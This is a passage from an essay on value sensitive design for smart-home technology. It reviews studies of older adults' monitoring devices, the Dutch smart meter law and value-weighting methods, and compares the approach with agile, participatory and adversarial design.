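Other studies have identified values without building anything. *User values of smart home energy management system* used interviews to learn what people value in a system that shifts energy use to off-peak hours. For *Visions, Values, and Videos* (2020), Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues showed 28 people two cartoons about food at home. In one, a robot cooks an imported fish while Paul watches television. In the other, Paula gets suggestions from an app, cycles to collect her groceries and cooks them herself.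 The researchers organised the discussions under convenience, trust, privacy and choice. These headings are useful for a design team, but they come from reactions to fictional homes.

*Ethics of technology and design ethics in socio-technical systems* (Fiore, 2020) turns values into requirements for connected appliances. It combines value sensitive design with a method from Italian architecture that moves from needs to requirements to performance. When Fiore sorted a list of values from value sensitive design into the needs in an Italian standard, six fell under the security of information and none under physical health. She placed even "human welfare" under comfort. A team that relied on such a list could protect Irene's data but forget to set a minimum temperature for her bedroom.

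Fiore's three closing guidelines are to protect privacy and give people access to their data, keep people in charge of decisions, and favour physical controls. For heating, she argues that anyone who feels too cold should be able to do something about it, and that a system that refuses should explain why. She reports no finished appliance and no trial with residents, so these ideas remain sensible proposals.

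### Six women and a pair of clocks

ETHOS (Ethical Technology in the Homes of Seniors), an Indiana University project, both changed its designs and tested them in homes. Huber and Camp (2017), in *User-Driven Design in Smart Homes*, describe a 15-step sequence of focus groups, surveys and prototypes. Participants rejected an early prototype, a mirror that displayed reminders, partly because a message about their medication might appear in the living room while they had guests.

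Participants also wanted to be able to turn monitoring off, have it restart by itself, and hide from their families that it was off. The team responded with the DigiSwitch, a touch screen in a picture frame. It let an older person pause any device for 30 minutes and see exactly what her caregiver could see. A function called "Me Time" kept the pause private.

The secrecy of "Me Time" creates a value tension, because a daughter may believe the system is watching over her mother when it isn't. The automatic restart keeps that risk fairly small, and without the secrecy some people would not dare to use the pause at all. One woman in the later trial said turning a device off would be like "slamming the door in someone's face".

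*How In-Home Technologies Mediate Caregiving Relationships in Later Life*, by Lorenzen Huber, Shankar and colleagues, reports on that trial. Six women aged 73 to 86 from a retirement community took part for six weeks. Two received only a smartphone. The other four received video cameras, a bedside mat that lit up and recorded their trips out of bed at night, and a Presence Clock, which lit up when someone was near a matching clock in the caregiver's home. Two of the four also had the DigiSwitch.

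Older people in the project's earlier focus groups had feared that monitoring would replace calls and visits. In the trial, the women's reported contact with their caregivers stayed the same or increased. The increase is weak evidence that the monitoring devices led to more contact, because only one of the four women who had them reported more frequent contact at the end than at the start, as did one of the two who had only a phone. One caregiver said she called less because she could see on the camera that all was well. She did not repeat this in later interviews and asked to leave the study early.

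When the researchers installed the devices, all four women said that privacy did not matter much to them. Two later changed their minds. One no longer felt comfortable walking to the kitchen in her underwear, and asked how to turn the camera off. If the designers had relied on what the women said at the start, they might have left out the control she later needed.

The Presence Clock also affected someone whose privacy the project had hardly considered. A woman who thought her brother was out of town saw from her clock that somebody was in his house. She suspected a burglar and phoned. Her brother said the clock must be faulty, but he had changed his plans and did not want to explain.

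This is better evidence than most household projects offer, because people lived with the devices and the team had changed the designs to suit them. But the women were well educated and already content with their relationships, and researchers visited often and repaired everything. The trial also had no comparison group with devices from an ordinary design process, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from designing for values.

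### The Dutch smart meter

The clearest change to a household technology came from politics. In 2008 the Dutch government proposed to make smart meters compulsory, with a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison for refusing one. The meters would have sent network companies quarter-hourly electricity readings and hourly gas readings. Someone could work out from these readings when a family gets up, goes out or leaves for a holiday.

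The Dutch consumers' association commissioned a legal study from Tilburg University, which concluded that the plan conflicted with the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. In April 2009 the Senate refused to pass the law. The version it accepted in 2011 let households refuse the meter, or have one without regular remote readings, and required consent for detailed readings.

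Residents gained a real choice, but not through value sensitive design, whose researchers analysed the case afterwards. An early study of what households would object to might have saved the government two years. It might also have failed, since the government could have ignored the researchers more easily than it could ignore the Senate.

A later analysis, *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, 2019), tried to measure how much each value matters for smart meters, using the best-worst method. Each respondent picks the most and the least important value, then compares all the others with those two. Suppose a respondent considers privacy twice as important as low cost and four times as important as appearance, and low cost twice as important as appearance. The weights are then 4/7 for privacy, 2/7 for low cost and 1/7 for appearance. If the answers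 are inconsistent, the method finds the weights that fit them most closely.

This method is more orderly than letting engineers guess, and it needs fewer comparisons than asking about every possible pair. But the weights measure only what the respondents prefer. Even if most of them gave privacy a low weight, a woman hiding from a violent former partner would have a strong claim to it.

### How completely do projects follow the method?

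These cases resemble the wider field. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) found 229 publications from 1996 to 2016 and could read 219 of them. Only 17 of those developed a technology with conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Of the rest, 106 came from related fields and carried out none of the three investigations, 63 only analysed what particular values mean, 22 contributed to individual methods and 11 proposed extensions.

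| What the project did or reported | Projects, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Proposed technical measures to serve the values | 17 |
| Began with the conceptual investigation | 16 |
| Described its empirical methods well enough for others to repeat them | 11 |
| Identified possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Recognised that values might conflict | 7 |
| Went back and forth between the investigations | 4 |
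| Gave a specific or repeatable method for finding stakeholders | 3 |
| Gave a structured, repeatable method for handling conflicts between values | 1 |

None of the 17 projects built a heating or water controller. The three closest to home life were a phone system that let parents monitor teenagers, a GPS tracker for people with dementia, and a project on play between parents and young children.

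The low figure for repeated investigation is the most worrying, because the three investigations are supposed to correct one another. In the leak valve example, the team had to revise its idea of safety after it interviewed Karim about his dialysis. A team that did each investigation only once might have asked him only what colour the warning light should be.

The counts cover only published research, so they may miss work inside companies and investigations that projects repeated without reporting it. They also don't measure whether anyone benefited. Winkler and Spiekermann themselves call for examples of good practice that researchers have evaluated for long-term effects. Recent research on the home has produced few. The 2026 study of Taiwanese families, for instance, recorded their disagreements in detail but did not test a new device with them.

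### Which values come first?

In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design has no ethical theory of its own. Without one, she argued, designers cannot tell values from mere preferences or justify a choice between values that conflict. A 2021 article on urban technology, listed by Delft Design for Values, similarly criticises the field's vague use of the word "values". The objection applies to the British photo study because its participants recorded what they were fond of, which is not always what matters morally.

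Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren largely accept the objection. They want designers to commit openly to a "mid-level" ethical theory, one more specific than a general philosophy such as utilitarianism but broad enough to guide many projects. Medical ethics works partly this way, with principles such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices.

The usual reply is that an open method lets people with different moral views work together. Van de Poel's test for what counts as a value also addresses part of the objection, since it excludes wishes such as a landlord's curiosity about his tenant's showers. Fiore treats some values as non-negotiable. She holds that a company may not trade away users' safety or environmental sustainability, because it is only one stakeholder among several.

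Her rule would stop a manufacturer from saving money on a temperature sensor that keeps people safe. It doesn't help when the two values it protects conflict, as when a cooler house uses less energy but could make Irene ill. It also doesn't settle the conflict between Karim's treatment and Grace's ceiling if the water might reach Grace's wiring, because both of them would appeal to safety.

An explicit theory would at least show how a team reached its decision. A team that prioritizes whoever faces the worst harm would protect Karim in most cases, and Grace could check whether it had applied that rule fairly. People would still disagree about the rule, but Manders-Huits is right that a team without an explicit theory can easily present its own preferences as the result of a method.

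### Who chooses the values, and when?

Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in 2009 that value sensitive design gave too much weight to values that researchers had listed in advance. They wanted designers to start with people's experience and discover values there. Winkler and Spiekermann's figures lend some support to this concern. Sixteen of the 17 projects began with conceptual work, although some teams may have consulted people while doing it.

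Alan Borning, who helped to found the approach, made related criticisms with Michael Muller in 2012. According to Nilsson and colleagues, Borning and Muller warned against claiming that values are universal and asked researchers to give participants a stronger voice. These criticisms came from a founder, which suggests that the approach can accommodate them, and some later projects have tried to do so.

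The Indiana project is a mixed example. The ETHOS website states that older people "systematically underestimate their electronic privacy risk", which sounds like a conclusion the team had reached on their behalf. But Huber and Camp report that the team revised its initial statement of values after listening to older people. At first it treated privacy as a matter for the individual, and it came to see privacy as depending on who receives the information. For example, the woman whose caregivers were two male friends pointed her camera at her formal living room, where it recorded little of her daily life. She thought she might have been more comfortable if her daughter had been watching.

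Still, two of the four women with cameras underestimated what constant video would be like. Designers should therefore begin by listening, as Le Dantec and his colleagues wanted, but should not drop a value just because nobody mentions it. They also need to ask again once people have lived with the device.

### Business decisions and later changes

Designers seldom control how a company makes money. Haines and colleagues became involved after the companies had chosen their products, and studying Wemo owners' values would not have paid for the servers that Belkin closed. Fiore proposes a professional code that would protect designers who refuse unethical requests and penalise those who comply. Such a code could help an engineer refuse to build a hidden microphone, but it would help less with a subscription, because the subscription may be ethical until the company raises the price.

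Some business risks can become design requirements, though. A manufacturer could require every plug and thermostat to keep working over the home network after its servers close. This costs money and may weaken the case for a subscription, so whoever controls the budget has to agree. Otherwise, residents have to rely on pressure from customers or the law, as Dutch households did.

People's values may also change after a product goes on sale. A family that welcomed a camera when their baby was born may want it gone when she is 13. Van de Poel has suggested three ways to prepare for such changes. Designers can make a product adaptable, so that someone can alter it later, or flexible, so that people can use it differently without altering it. They can also make it robust, so that it still serves people well if their values change.

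In a thermostat, software updates provide adaptability, a choice of schedules provides flexibility, and a dial that always works provides some robustness. But a company that can update a thermostat to respect new values can also update it to serve its own interests. Changes that reduce a resident's control should therefore require her consent, though security fixes may have to go ahead without it.

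### Values in two-week cycles

Software companies might be more willing to adopt value sensitive design if it fitted how they already work. Many use agile development, in which a team builds a product in short cycles, often about two weeks long, and asks for feedback after each one. In *Agile as a Vehicle for Values*, Umbrello and Gambelin (2021) propose fitting the three investigations into this cycle. The team considers values while it plans, carries out the technical investigation while it builds, and studies stakeholders' responses when it evaluates the result. It then uses strong objections ("dams") and widely shared wishes ("flows") to plan the next version.

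The proposal addresses two weaknesses of earlier projects. Agile teams have to repeat their work, which only four of Winkler and Spiekermann's 17 projects reported doing. The proposal also involves the managers who decide what the team builds next, so it may influence the product more than a study by outside researchers would.

Umbrello and Gambelin say that the two methods combine "seamlessly". They support this with diagrams and examples but report no trial with a working team. In the first cycle, the team would build something before studying how stakeholders respond. Winkler and Spiekermann recommend doing the study first when a project may not get a second chance. Their advice applies to anything expensive to alter, such as a valve that a plumber has already fitted.

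Two weeks is also too short to learn how a household lives with its heating. The woman who came to dislike her camera needed several weeks to notice the problem, and a thermostat that works well in October may fail in January. Feedback tends to come from customers, so designers might never hear from Grace, who has no account for the valve upstairs. Umbrello and Gambelin include stakeholder analysis to find people like her, but a team that is behind schedule could easily skip it.

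Critics blame agile development's fast pace for poor decisions. Advocates of value sensitive design argue that its longer view could correct this, and it could if the company set aside time for it. For example, a thermostat team could improve its menus every two weeks but change the minimum temperature or the learning software only after a winter's trial. The update that drained Nest batteries and left owners in cold houses shows why companies should not test every new version on households.

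### Participatory and adversarial design

In participatory design, the people who will live with a technology help decide what the design team builds and can reject its ideas, whereas a value sensitive design team may interview people and then decide by itself. Participatory design grew out of Scandinavian projects of the 1970s, in which researchers and trade unions helped workers influence the computer systems that employers were introducing.

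Value sensitive design and participatory design overlap. The focus groups in Indiana, for example, had something close to a veto when they rejected the mirror. Estrada and colleagues (2024) combined both approaches with field research in *They Make Us Old Before We're Old*, their work on voice assistants for older adults.

Participatory design is better than value sensitive design at preventing experts from speaking for residents, but its workshops favour people who have free time and enjoy discussing technology. In a family, that may be the person who already controls the devices. It can also miss people who will never use the product, whom value sensitive design is meant to identify. In Leila's flat, a participatory project would give her and Karim a say in whether the landlord should install a valve at all, but the organisers would still have to remember to invite Grace.

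Adversarial design, which Carl DiSalvo set out in a 2012 book of that name, uses objects to bring political disagreements into the open instead of settling them. One of his examples, Natural Fuse, connected household power sockets to a network of plants. People could choose a "selfless" or a "selfish" setting, and too much selfish use could kill somebody else's plant. This would be a poor way to heat a home, but the project made people see a conflict over shared energy that they would not notice when using an ordinary socket.

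An adversarial version of Leila's valve might display the landlord's name on the kitchen wall whenever he looked at her water use. This would not help Karim, who needs a treatment setting and a working lever to get through his dialysis. But if the landlord insisted on seeing the data, a public argument might change his mind, while more interviews about values probably would not.
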